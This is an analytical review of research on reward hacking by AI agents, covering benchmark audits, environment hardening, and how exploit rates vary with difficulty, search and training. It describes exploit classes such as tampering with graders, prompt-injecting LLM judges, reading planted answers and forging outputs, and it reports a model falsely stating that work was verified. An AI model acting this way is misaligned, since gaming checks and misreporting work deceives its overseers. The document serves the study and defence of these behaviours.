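If the same model runs in a loose environment and then in a hardened one, any difference in its exploit rate beyond chance comes from the environment. Nobody reported such a comparison when Sakana AI repaired the AI CUDA Engineer's grader. Two published experiments make this comparison, one on small machine-learning tasks and one on longer data-engineering tasks.

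The comparison needs a measure of looseness that does not come from the agent under study. If researchers call an environment loose because agents often hack it, using that looseness to explain the hacking is circular. Researchers usually avoid this by attacking the environment on purpose and seeing which attacks work.

### Attacking the environment on purpose

The simplest attacker is a script like Atinafu and Cohen's, which shows whether two known exploits are open and reveals nothing about any others.

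An automated auditor can look for exploits that nobody has listed. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one called BenchJack, built on the coding agent Claude Code. BenchJack maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, checks the code for eight classes of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model in a normal run. But BenchJack reads the benchmark's source code while planning, so its results show which exploits are possible, and an ordinary agent might find far fewer.

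| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes affect the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code that the agent supplies |
| Prompt injection | A language model acts as judge and takes the agent's answer as instructions |
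| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the expected word somewhere |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written itself |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them without solving any tasks. One of the nine, MLE-bench, consists of machine-learning competitions, which are close to what research agents do. If MLE-bench's scoring code crashes on a submission, the grader records a missing score, and the rest of the program does not treat this as a failure.

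The number of flaws is a poor measure of how loose an environment is. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can do more damage than dozens that affect one task each.

A similar audit preceded BenchJack. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an exploit agent from the University of California, Berkeley, scored highly on eight benchmarks in April 2026 without solving any tasks. It scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a set of desktop computing tasks.

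*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) took 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks and told ordinary agents to pass the grader without doing the work. After more than 40,000 runs, agents had hacked 395 tasks at least once, and a second round of attacks confirmed 331 of these, or 18% of the original tasks. Of the 3,632 successful hacks in the collection, 62% passed the tests with a solution that contained no real logic, 29% made up the expected output, and 12% replaced or altered software on the machine (a hack can belong to several categories). Most exploits were specific to a task, so a maintainer cannot remove them all by repairing the shared harness.

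### An audit finds only what the auditor can find

OSWorld's measured looseness rose from 73% in the April audit to over 90% in BenchJack's audit a month later. The increase is more likely due to a better attack than to a change in the benchmark or the selection of tasks.

Audits of Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, disagree even more. Bercovich and colleagues include 14 of them in their collection of hackable tasks. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers, counts 47, apparently by applying a looser standard to the same hacks. BenchJack scored close to 100% because the agent and the grader share an environment, a flaw that affects every task.

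Zeng and colleagues also had three models attack the same 102 command-line tasks. When told to hack but given no other help, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 23% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 70%. When they could also read the grader's code, Gemini succeeded in 83% and Claude in 99%. An evaluator who tested these environments only with Gemini, and didn't show it the code, would conclude that they were fairly tight.

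An audit counts only the exploits that the auditor can find, so it gives a lower bound on how many are open. The looseness measure therefore depends partly on the auditor's own capability, even though it was supposed to exclude capability. The bound is most useful when the auditor is stronger than the agent under study, or has advantages that the agent lacks, such as access to the grader's code. It becomes less reliable as new agents catch up with the auditor.

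A model's willingness to hack can also affect the measure. In the *Terminal Wrench* runs, although all the agents were instructed to hack, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Opus may have found fewer exploits, or it may have been less willing to use them. Its smaller share of successful hacks is therefore weak evidence about how many exploits were available to it.

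An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by planting exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds a hidden solution and readable tests to existing tasks, so the experimenter knows what was added and can log every use. The earlier *Hack-Verifiable Environments* also varies how deeply the solution is hidden. But the logging detects only the use of planted exploits, and the tasks may contain others.

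### Locking the evaluator in three machine-learning tasks

Atinafu and Cohen come closest to testing the effect of tightening the environment on research work. Their agents try to improve a model that predicts credit risk, classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, or judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The experiment compares four environments. In the open one, the agent can change the scoring script and the training code can read the test data. The second locks the evaluator by computing the score with an untouched copy of the scoring script stored elsewhere, though the agent can still edit the one in its folder. The third blocks access to the test data during training, and the fourth combines both defences.

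| Environment | Script tampers successfully | Script leaks test data | Language-model agents compromise the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The language models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion, both far weaker than the models behind current research agents. Each completed 240 episodes per environment, prompted to improve the metric with no mention of tampering. All the compromises came from edits to the evaluator. The file log showed no reads of test data during training, but it can miss reads made through a separate program.

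Blocking the test data therefore made no difference to the natural agents, even though the script had shown that this route was unprotected. A designer who looked only at the script's results would rank the two defences equally.

The 50% figure is suspicious because both models tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their episodes, despite their difference in size. Each model ran with two agent templates, which Atinafu and Cohen call naive and instruction, for 120 episodes each. If one template always led to an edit of the scoring script and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 0.5 for both models. The compromise rate in the environments with an open evaluator was also 0.5, which would also fit a template that produces the same effective edit every time.

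Atinafu and Cohen do not report attempts by template, so this explanation is a conjecture. The figure may also be rounded. It should be possible to check using their released code and records. If the conjecture is right, the 50% results from the set-up and is weak evidence of how often language models tamper, because adding a third template that never touched the script would have lowered the rate to 33%.

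The fall to zero does not depend on where the attempts came from, but the design guarantees it, since an edit to the agent's copy of the script cannot change a score computed from another copy. The experiment confirms that the evaluator was locked properly, but it could not have shown that locking the evaluator fails.

Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25% to 31% for the natural agents, but using both defences added only about 2% for a control agent that made no edits. The control agent also triggered no false positives for tampering or leakage.

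### Four defences on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's experiment is larger and uses much stronger models. Its baseline is meant to resemble common practice, with the grader's metadata next to the task files and no strict separation between folders. The hardened version adds four measures:

- Reduced file access removes the grader's metadata and limits which folders the agent can see.
- Randomised outputs change file names, or insert a random code that must carry through the intermediate files.
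- Hardened boundaries keep the grader outside the sandbox, protect its files and reject output in the wrong format.
- Step verification recomputes intermediate results or requires evidence that the agent ran each step.

| Environment | Exploit rate | Fall from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% | – |
| Reduced file access only | 4.1% | 2.4 points |
| Randomised outputs only | 5.2% | 1.3 points |
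| Hardened boundaries only | 3.8% | 2.7 points |
| Step verification only | 4.4% | 2.1 points |
| All four | 0.8% | 5.7 points |

The four separate falls add up to 8.5 points, more than the 6.5 points there were to remove, so more than one measure must be able to prevent some of the same exploits. For example, step verification and stricter output checks could each stop an agent from inventing the result of a skipped step. As with capability and looseness, there is no unique way to divide the total fall among the measures.

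The measures are also complementary, as Thaman says, because no single one gets the rate below 3.8%. If each measure removed a fixed fraction of whatever the others left, the combined rate would be about 1.3%, not far from the observed 0.8%. Thaman did not test the measures in pairs or threes, so we can't tell how much the fourth would add for a maintainer who already had the other three.

It is unclear what the 6.5% covers. Thaman describes it as an average across all models and tasks, but the exploit rates of the 13 models on the standard tasks average 4.6%. Even performance optimisation, the task family with the most exploits, averages 5.4%. Thaman also ran harder versions of the tasks, where the average is 9.2%, so a mixture with about 42% hard tasks would give 6.5%.

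Two other figures are evidence against such a mixture. The baseline success rate is 83.2%, almost the same as the 13-model average of 83.1% on the standard tasks, and harder tasks should have lowered it. The confidence interval for the fall, 4.8 to 6.6 points, is about as wide as one would expect from 275 observations per model across 13 models, which is the number in the main comparison. If the baseline was a fresh set of runs on the standard tasks, chance alone would rarely raise the average from 4.6% to 6.5%.

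If the right baseline is 4.6% and the 0.8% figure is correct, hardening removed just over 80% of the exploits instead of the 88% that Thaman reports. That would still be a large reduction, but calculating its exact size requires the original logs.

Success barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the sample size above, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about two points to a rise of about one. If every removed exploit had earned a pass and the agents had failed those tasks without it, success would have fallen by nearly six points. Many of the exploits must therefore have earned nothing, or the agents must have solved the tasks honestly once the shortcut was gone, as o3 did with the service log. The second possibility would mean that the agents could have done the work honestly but chose the shortcut, though the averages can't show how common this was.

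### Did the agents stop trying?

Hardening the environment can close an exploit without making the agent any less willing to use it. A fall in successful exploits is therefore evidence that the environment is more secure. To tell whether the agent's behaviour also changed, researchers have to count its attempts.

Attempted tampering and successful tampering are easy to confuse. Atinafu and Cohen write in their abstract that locking the evaluator eliminates tampering attempts, but their results measure successful compromise. An agent in the locked environment could edit its copy of the scoring script in half of its episodes and still have a compromise rate of zero. The same agent would tamper successfully in the next environment without a lock.

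Thaman's exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 4.1% when file access was reduced, but it could have fallen even if the agents were just as willing to exploit the environment. The rate includes some failed attempts as well as successes, but once the grader's metadata is removed, an agent that would have read it leaves no attempt to count.

With step verification, by contrast, an agent can still forge an intermediate file, but the forgery no longer works. Verification should also make forgeries easier to detect, which would raise the measured rate. The rate instead fell to 4.4%, so some agents may have noticed the check and decided not to forge anything. This is only a possible reading, because Thaman does not report attempts and successes separately.

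If attempts and successes are counted separately, a steady attempt rate with no successes would mean that the agents were still trying to circumvent their constraints and the environment was stopping them. If attempts fell too, the agents might have responded to the visible defence, or failed to notice an exploit that was now better hidden. A rise in attempts would suggest that agents try other routes when the obvious one fails.

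### Do other exploits replace the closed ones?

According to the capability explanation, an agent that loses one route will look for another. Wang and colleagues tested whether another route existed. A coding agent patched each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit, which then almost always failed. When BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks again, it found new exploits. The hackable share fell by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks.

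The benchmarks that resisted the second audit tended to have strong isolation and predictable scoring from the start. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, patches were easy to bypass. Wang and colleagues continued the cycle on the four best benchmarks, and after three rounds fewer than 10% of the tasks in each were hackable. BenchJack found no remaining exploits in OSWorld and WebArena, two of the four. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching, so a stronger or different attacker might still succeed.

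Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved each grader into a separate sandbox. When Claude Opus 5 had a guide to publicly documented exploits, its attacks succeeded in 95% of runs before the move and 18% after it. But when Opus could read the grader's code, its success rate fell only from 99% to 96%, because it found exploits that still worked. In one task, for example, the files it submitted could still replace the genuine tests.

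Repeated repairs to the environment worked better than collecting exploits and patching them all at once. After up to 15 attacks and a single repair, attacks by Opus with the grader's code still succeeded in 72.5% of runs. After a cycle in which one agent attacked and another repaired, they succeeded in 63%. The single repair also made the grader reject more honest work, so the ordinary pass rate fell from 94% to 83%. When Zeng and colleagues added checks to protect honest solutions, the pass rate returned to 94%, but Opus's attacks succeeded in 83% of runs.

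A low exploit rate after hardening means little unless honest agents can still pass. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) checks this on tasks where agents repair live software systems. A known correct repair must pass, doing nothing must fail, and adversarial agents try to game each task before its release.

These attackers were instructed to hack, so they show that substitute exploits exist, as Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy requires, but not that an agent with an ordinary task would look for one. In Atinafu and Cohen's runs with natural agents, the test data remained open when the evaluator was locked, yet neither model switched to it in 240 episodes. But models this weak may not have realised that their first exploit had stopped working, in which case they had no reason to switch.

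*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports a small shift of this kind after a different intervention, which included a way for agents to report a faulty task. The share of runs a judge classified as heuristic shortcuts rose from 6.9% to 9.4%, but the share with either reward hacking or a heuristic shortcut fell from 28.3% to 13.9%, so substitution offset only a small part of the improvement. A hardened grader might lead to more substitution, because it blocks an exploit without giving the agent an acceptable alternative.

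### Which models still get through?

Thaman reports the 0.8% exploit rate that remains after hardening only as an average over the 13 models. If each model had 275 observations, that would be about 29 runs, which could be spread evenly or all come from one model. If DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced all 29, its rate would be about 10.5%, not far below its 13.9% on the standard tasks. Hardening would then have worked on every model except the one that exploits most often. Such a difference is plausible, since read-only test files also stopped some models more than others on the impossible coding tasks.

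Zeng and colleagues report results by model, but only for attackers instructed to hack. They used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to find and repair exploits in the 102 command-line tasks, then attacked each task three times with each of three stronger models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, as a rough measure of capability, each model's ordinary pass rate before hardening.

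| Model | Ordinary pass rate | Told to hack: before | After | Also given the grader's code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

Before hardening, Opus without the grader's code succeeded at hacking three times as often as Gemini, a gap of 47 percentage points. After hardening, the gap was four points, small enough to be due to chance. The gap also narrowed sharply in log-odds, from 2.04 to 0.43, so the interaction between model and environment is not just a result of measuring in percentage points. In these tasks, much of the stronger model's advantage at hacking depended on the loose environment.

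When the models had the grader's code, the gap between Opus and Gemini instead widened after hardening, from 16 points to 23. Both had been close to the maximum before hardening, which left little room for a difference, and in log-odds this gap narrowed too. Models can therefore look equally unable to hack a hardened environment when they lack information about it, but quite different when they have that information. This matters because many research agents can read their own grader, as o3 could on RE-Bench.

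The results also suggest that a repair can work against models stronger than the one that made it. Luna's repairs greatly reduced successful attacks by stronger models, while ordinary pass rates stayed within about two points of their original level. But Opus with the grader's code still attacked successfully in most of its runs, so the repairs are far from a guarantee against more capable agents.

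Every attacker was told to hack, so these rates mostly measure whether a model can find and carry out an exploit. Running the same three models on the same hardened tasks without that instruction would show more about their willingness to hack. As attackers without the code, the three had similar success rates, between 8% and 12%, so if one hacked far more often than the others when not told to, a difference in skill probably wouldn't explain it.

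## Does circumvention rise with task difficulty and search power?

With the model still fixed, an experimenter can vary how hard the task is to do honestly, how well an exploit is hidden, or how many attempts the agent gets. Making the task harder should mainly raise the chance that the agent uses an exploit it has found. Hiding the exploit better should lower the chance that the agent finds it, and allowing more attempts should raise that chance. If capability drives circumvention, stronger models should keep finding exploits that are hidden too well for weaker ones to find.

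### Harder honest work

Thaman wrote a hard variant of every step in the Reward Hacking Benchmark. Each variant has two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, adversarial inputs and more hidden checks. The median successful honest run takes 23 tool calls on the hard variants, up from 12. The table shows eight of the 13 models, and its last column gives the factor by which the odds of an exploit rose.

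| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 | 1.8 |
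| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 | 1.8 |

The exploit rate rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models. It rose most in percentage points for the models that already exploited most, but the odds of exploiting rose by the largest factor for models that rarely did. Thaman notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rise is not statistically significant on its own. If each Claude 4.5 model had about 275 hard runs, as in the main comparison, the two used exploits about eight times in total, compared with none on the standard tasks. The probability of that happening by chance is below 1%, so their clean record probably doesn't extend to harder tasks.

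Thaman attributes the rise to the honest solution becoming more complex relative to the shortcut, and says that the available exploits stay the same. But the hard variants also contain more decoy files, which Thaman's description of the hardened environment lists among the things an agent could misuse. The runs are also longer, which gives an agent more chances to come across an exploit.

A simple formula shows how much the extra length could matter. If each tool call has the same independent chance p of leading to an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in n calls is

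1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the standard tasks, the 13 models used exploits in 4.6% of runs on average. If the chance of an exploit per call stayed the same, lengthening the runs from 12 calls to 23 would raise that rate to 1 − 0.954^(23/12), or 8.6%, compared with the 9.2% observed on the hard variants. For o3, the same calculation predicts 21.4%, slightly above the observed 19.6%. So longer runs alone could explain the whole rise for the models that exploit often. For DeepSeek-V3, the calculation predicts only 1.1%, well below the observed 3.9%, though its standard rate of 0.6% reflects only one or two runs with exploits.

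Thaman also linked the steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the output of the one before. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The extra opportunity to exploit cannot explain the jump, because if the probability of an exploit were the same at every step, a fifth step would raise the rate by at most a quarter of its four-step value. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. The agent can test its own output on the earlier steps, but it must submit the fifth without knowing whether it is right, which makes a shortcut more attractive.

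The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five represents about five chains out of 65. Thaman also built chains from small calibration tasks, such as validating dates, and says they reproduce the general trend at lower rates. Those tasks do not become uncheckable at the fifth step, so if the jump appears in these chains too, something else must be causing it. A cleaner test would compare the fourth and fifth steps when agents do them separately, as they did in the main experiment, but Thaman does not report rates by step.

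### Harder games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies difficulty more cleanly. Its agents play text games and can access a simulated folder, where the experimenters have planted the answer and a buggy copy of the game's source code. In Wordle, where the agent must guess a five-letter word, the bug pads a short guess with letters from the secret word. The software flags a hack whenever an agent reads the answer or exploits the bug.

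The experimenters set five levels of difficulty for three games. In Wordle they cut the guesses from six to two, which makes honest success mostly a matter of luck. In the Tower of Hanoi they increased the disks from three to seven, and in the 15-puzzle they shuffled the tiles more. Five models played each game ten times at each level. Across most models and games, the hack rate rose with each increase in difficulty. Ten runs give only a rough rate (the standard error is about 16 points when the true rate is 50%), so the consistent rise is better evidence than any single rate.

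Longer runs could again contribute to higher circumvention in the Tower of Hanoi, where the shortest solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven. But harder versions of Wordle allow fewer guesses, so a rise there suggests that agents look for ways around the rules when they seem unlikely to succeed within them.

Describing the stakes as higher affected hacking much less than making the game harder. The same five models hacked about as often when the prompt said their existence depended on winning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less. In two-player games, describing the opponent as very weak or cutting-edge shifted most models' hack rates by less than one standard error. Forbidding hacks reduced the rate for every model but did not bring it to zero.

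Some of the flagged hacks may be innocent. The standard Wordle prompt mentions the folder and doesn't forbid reading it, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

Harder tasks can also reduce circumvention, if the exploit builds on the honest solution. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one test was wrong. To pass every test, a model had to solve the problem and then make an exception for the faulty test, so a model too weak to solve the problem couldn't complete the exploit. The easy problems were among the most exploited of the study's eight settings. Similarly, the models Zhong and colleagues tested cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks.

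Task length also matters in Zhao and colleagues' software projects. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test results grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But code size is a weak predictor (R² = 0.21), and the gap also includes failures that don't involve circumvention.

### Better-hidden exploits

A separate experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* kept Wordle the same but varied how hard the answer was to find, using six levels. At level 0, the prompt gives the location of the file containing the answer. At level 1, the file is in the agent's home folder among decoys, so the agent must list the folder's contents to find it. The file is one folder deep at level 2 and two deep at level 3, and level 4 adds more folders and decoys. At level 5, the file is encrypted and the key is in a different folder. Each model played 30 times at each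 level.

Hack rates fell as the answer became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the answer in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell more gradually, but the paper shows them only in a chart and does not discuss their order.

This is the most direct test so far of the prediction that stronger models hold out longer, and the result weakly supports it. On the benchmark's games with a hidden answer, the three models that held out longer won 65% to 73% of the games in which they didn't hack, while Qwen and Kimi won 63% and 57%. But with only five models, chance alone would give the two that gave up early the lowest win rates one time in ten, and the difference between GPT-5-Codex and Qwen is only two percentage points.

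Lack of skill probably doesn't explain the zeros at level 1, since listing a folder takes one command. Qwen also read hidden answers in 12% of its trials across the whole set of games, where the file is normally one folder down. Qwen and Kimi apparently did not look for an answer in Wordle unless the prompt pointed to one, and they may have taken the pointer as permission. The fall from 100% to zero therefore reflects their readiness to search more than their skill at it. Level 5 is a better test of skill because the agent has to find the key and decrypt the file.

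The full leaderboard covers 12 models and 21 games. A trial is three games in a row, with memory carried over, and counts as a hack if the agent hacks in any of them. The average also includes two exploits from two-player games: reading the opponent's instructions and tampering with them.

| Model | Read hidden answer | Exploited bug | Average hack rate, four exploits | Games won without hacking |
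|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 9.5% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 25.9% | 56.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 20.2% | 55.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 19.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 23.3% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 8.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 50% | 22.7% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 28.5% | 50.7% |
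| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 40% | 10.0% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 9.0% | 39.6% |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 without Gemma, so there is little sign of a general trend with capability. The win rate is also an imperfect measure of capability because it leaves out games in which the agent hacked. A model that hacks mainly in hard games is therefore scored mostly on easier ones.

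A model's rate for one exploit is a weak predictor of its rate for another, so a single planted exploit is a poor basis for ranking models. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden answer but exploited the bug in 28% of trials. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of trials but tampered with them in only 5.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did each in about a third of trials.

### More attempts

The formula above also describes what happens when an agent gets more attempts at a task. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents redesign learning algorithms, raising OpenAI's Codex agent from the lowest reasoning effort to the highest, for example, increased the median number of evaluations in a four-hour run from 4 to 16. The next table applies the formula to three invented chances per attempt.

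| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 39.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 18.5% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The measured difference between two models depends on how many attempts they get. A model with a 5% chance of circumvention per attempt is 4.5 points ahead of one with a 0.5% chance after one attempt, and 48 points ahead after 16. But models with chances of 5% and 20% are almost indistinguishable after 100 attempts. A benchmark that allows few attempts can therefore make a dangerous model look safe, and unequal models can look the same if the benchmark allows very many.

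Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that half of all tasks have no usable exploit and the other half have a 10% chance per attempt. The average chance is 5%, but after 16 attempts the exploit rate is 41%, rather than the 56% that independent attempts would give, and it can never exceed 50%. Agents also learn from earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games. They often needed several games to find the answer file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again, so counting hacks instead of runs would exaggerate how often a model discovers an exploit.

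Reasoning effort also changes what an agent does with each attempt. In *AI4AI-Bench*, the share of submissions that altered the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 64% at the highest. The benchmark's figures on effort do not cover circumvention, but an agent that proposes more ambitious honest changes may also think of more elaborate exploits.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning effort on circumvention directly by running six models at low and high effort, which for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. All six had higher exploit rates at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In one such setting, a sales agent can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale. The Claude models did this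 less often when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did it more often.

More reasoning gives a model time to find an exploit, but also time to decide against using it. Each of the two Claude models had its highest exploit rate, or tied for it, with no reasoning, which suggests that some of their exploits were nearly automatic. The study probably understates how much extra search helps, because its designers chose exploits that were easy enough for weak models to carry out. A larger budget should matter more when an exploit is hard to find.

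Exploits can take many steps and still use fewer tokens than honest work. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long software tasks, found attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more. Attempts used only 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest runs of the same task did, and none earned a reward. An agent limited to ten steps could not have tried the longest exploits, regardless of its tendency to cheat.

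Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden test results as their agents searched for longer. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in the later steps. It stayed flatter with a search method that always returns to the best program so far. The growth may not reflect circumvention if agents keep adding a fix for each visible test without repairing the underlying design.

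Evidence from real use is also indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of OpenAI staff's coding work, though absolute rates were low. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, knowing that it hadn't been. OpenAI suspects that part of the increase comes from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, but does not give rates by effort.

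For research tasks, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) includes most of the experiment needed. It ran six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, with the same model (GPT-5.4), the same code editor and 100 steps per run. It measured how much each strategy improved the results but did not count circumvention. Auditing those 324 runs would show whether the search strategy affects circumvention when the model and tools stay the same.

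### Larger models

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the classic study of capability, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated environments, including traffic control. The reward in each was a flawed stand-in for the real goal. They varied the agents' network size, training time, how finely they could choose their actions and how clearly they could observe their surroundings. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the real goal. In some cases behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold, so a trend measured on weaker agents would not have predicted the change.

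Recent studies of language models have found that hacking can rise or fall with model size. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which used coding tasks with an exploitable grader, the hacking score was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. The paper describes a threshold of scale below which hacking is not visible. Hacking emerged together with a measurable ability to predict what the grader would accept, as one would expect if an agent has to understand a grader before it can exploit it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, larger models that answered questions about images hacked less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the best combination of reward and data.

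The opposite results can both be true, since the two effects of capability can balance differently across tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models.

### Difficulty depends on the model

A simple calculation shows how hacking could move to harder tasks as models improve, as Gabor and colleagues warned. Suppose that an agent keeps trying until it passes. Each attempt has a chance h of passing honestly and a chance p of passing through an exploit. The chance that the run ends in an exploit within n attempts is then

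[p / (p + h)] × [1 − (1 − p − h)ⁿ]

The fraction p / (p + h) is the chance that the agent finds the exploit before the honest solution, and the rest of the formula is the chance that it passes at all. The next table uses invented numbers. On each attempt, the strong model is three times as likely as the weak one to pass by using an exploit, and each run allows 20 attempts.

| Task and model | Honest pass per attempt | Exploit per attempt | Runs ending in an exploit |
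|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, weak model | 5% | 1% | 12% |
| Easy task, strong model | 40% | 3% | 7% |
| Hard task, weak model | 0.5% | 1% | 17% |
| Hard task, strong model | 5% | 3% | 30% |

The strong model usually finishes the easy task before it comes across the exploit, but it has no such advantage on the hard task, where its greater skill at exploits shows. Search power also has an uneven effect. Doubling the budget to 40 attempts leaves the strong model's circumvention rate at 7% on the easy task but raises the weak model's rate from 17% to 30% on the hard one.

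The calculation applies to tasks with a pass mark. Many research tasks, such as METR's fine-tuning task, are open-ended, and on these even a very capable model keeps encountering opportunities to cheat after it succeeds honestly.

Comparing models at the same level of difficulty therefore means choosing tasks so that every model has about the same honest success rate. Thaman reports exploit rates but not success rates for the hard variants, so they can't be used for this comparison. The games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* could be. An experimenter could add disks to the Tower of Hanoi until each model won half of its games honestly, then plant the same exploit for all of them.

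## Could differences in training explain the differences between models?

Even if an evaluator matched tasks so that every model succeeded equally often, the models would still differ in their training. A stronger model has often had more reinforcement learning (RL) than a weaker one. Its training tasks may also have been easier or harder to exploit, and its developer may or may not have penalised detected exploits. A gap in exploit rates between a strong and a weak model might therefore have little to do with capability.

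### Two DeepSeek models with the same base

Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in order to isolate post-training. The table breaks down their exploit rates by task family.

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimisation | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| File reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |
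| Overall | 0.6% | 13.9% |

V3's figures for the separate families are too low for the number of runs, as explained earlier, but the overall gap is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. The agreement between the four families is weaker evidence for training as the cause than it seems, because any other difference between the two models could affect all four.

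V3's post-training included RL as well as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples, so Thaman's description of it as "SFT-focused" is incomplete. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples and then applied RL with prompts that covered coding, mathematics, writing and role-play. RL also shaped some of the fine-tuning examples, because DeepSeek generated the reasoning data with an internal R1 model and with expert models trained with RL.

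R1-Zero had no fine-tuning on examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. It rewarded only correct answers and the right format. The comparison is therefore between a model trained with some RL and a great many examples of good answers, and a model whose only training after pretraining was RL on reasoning problems.

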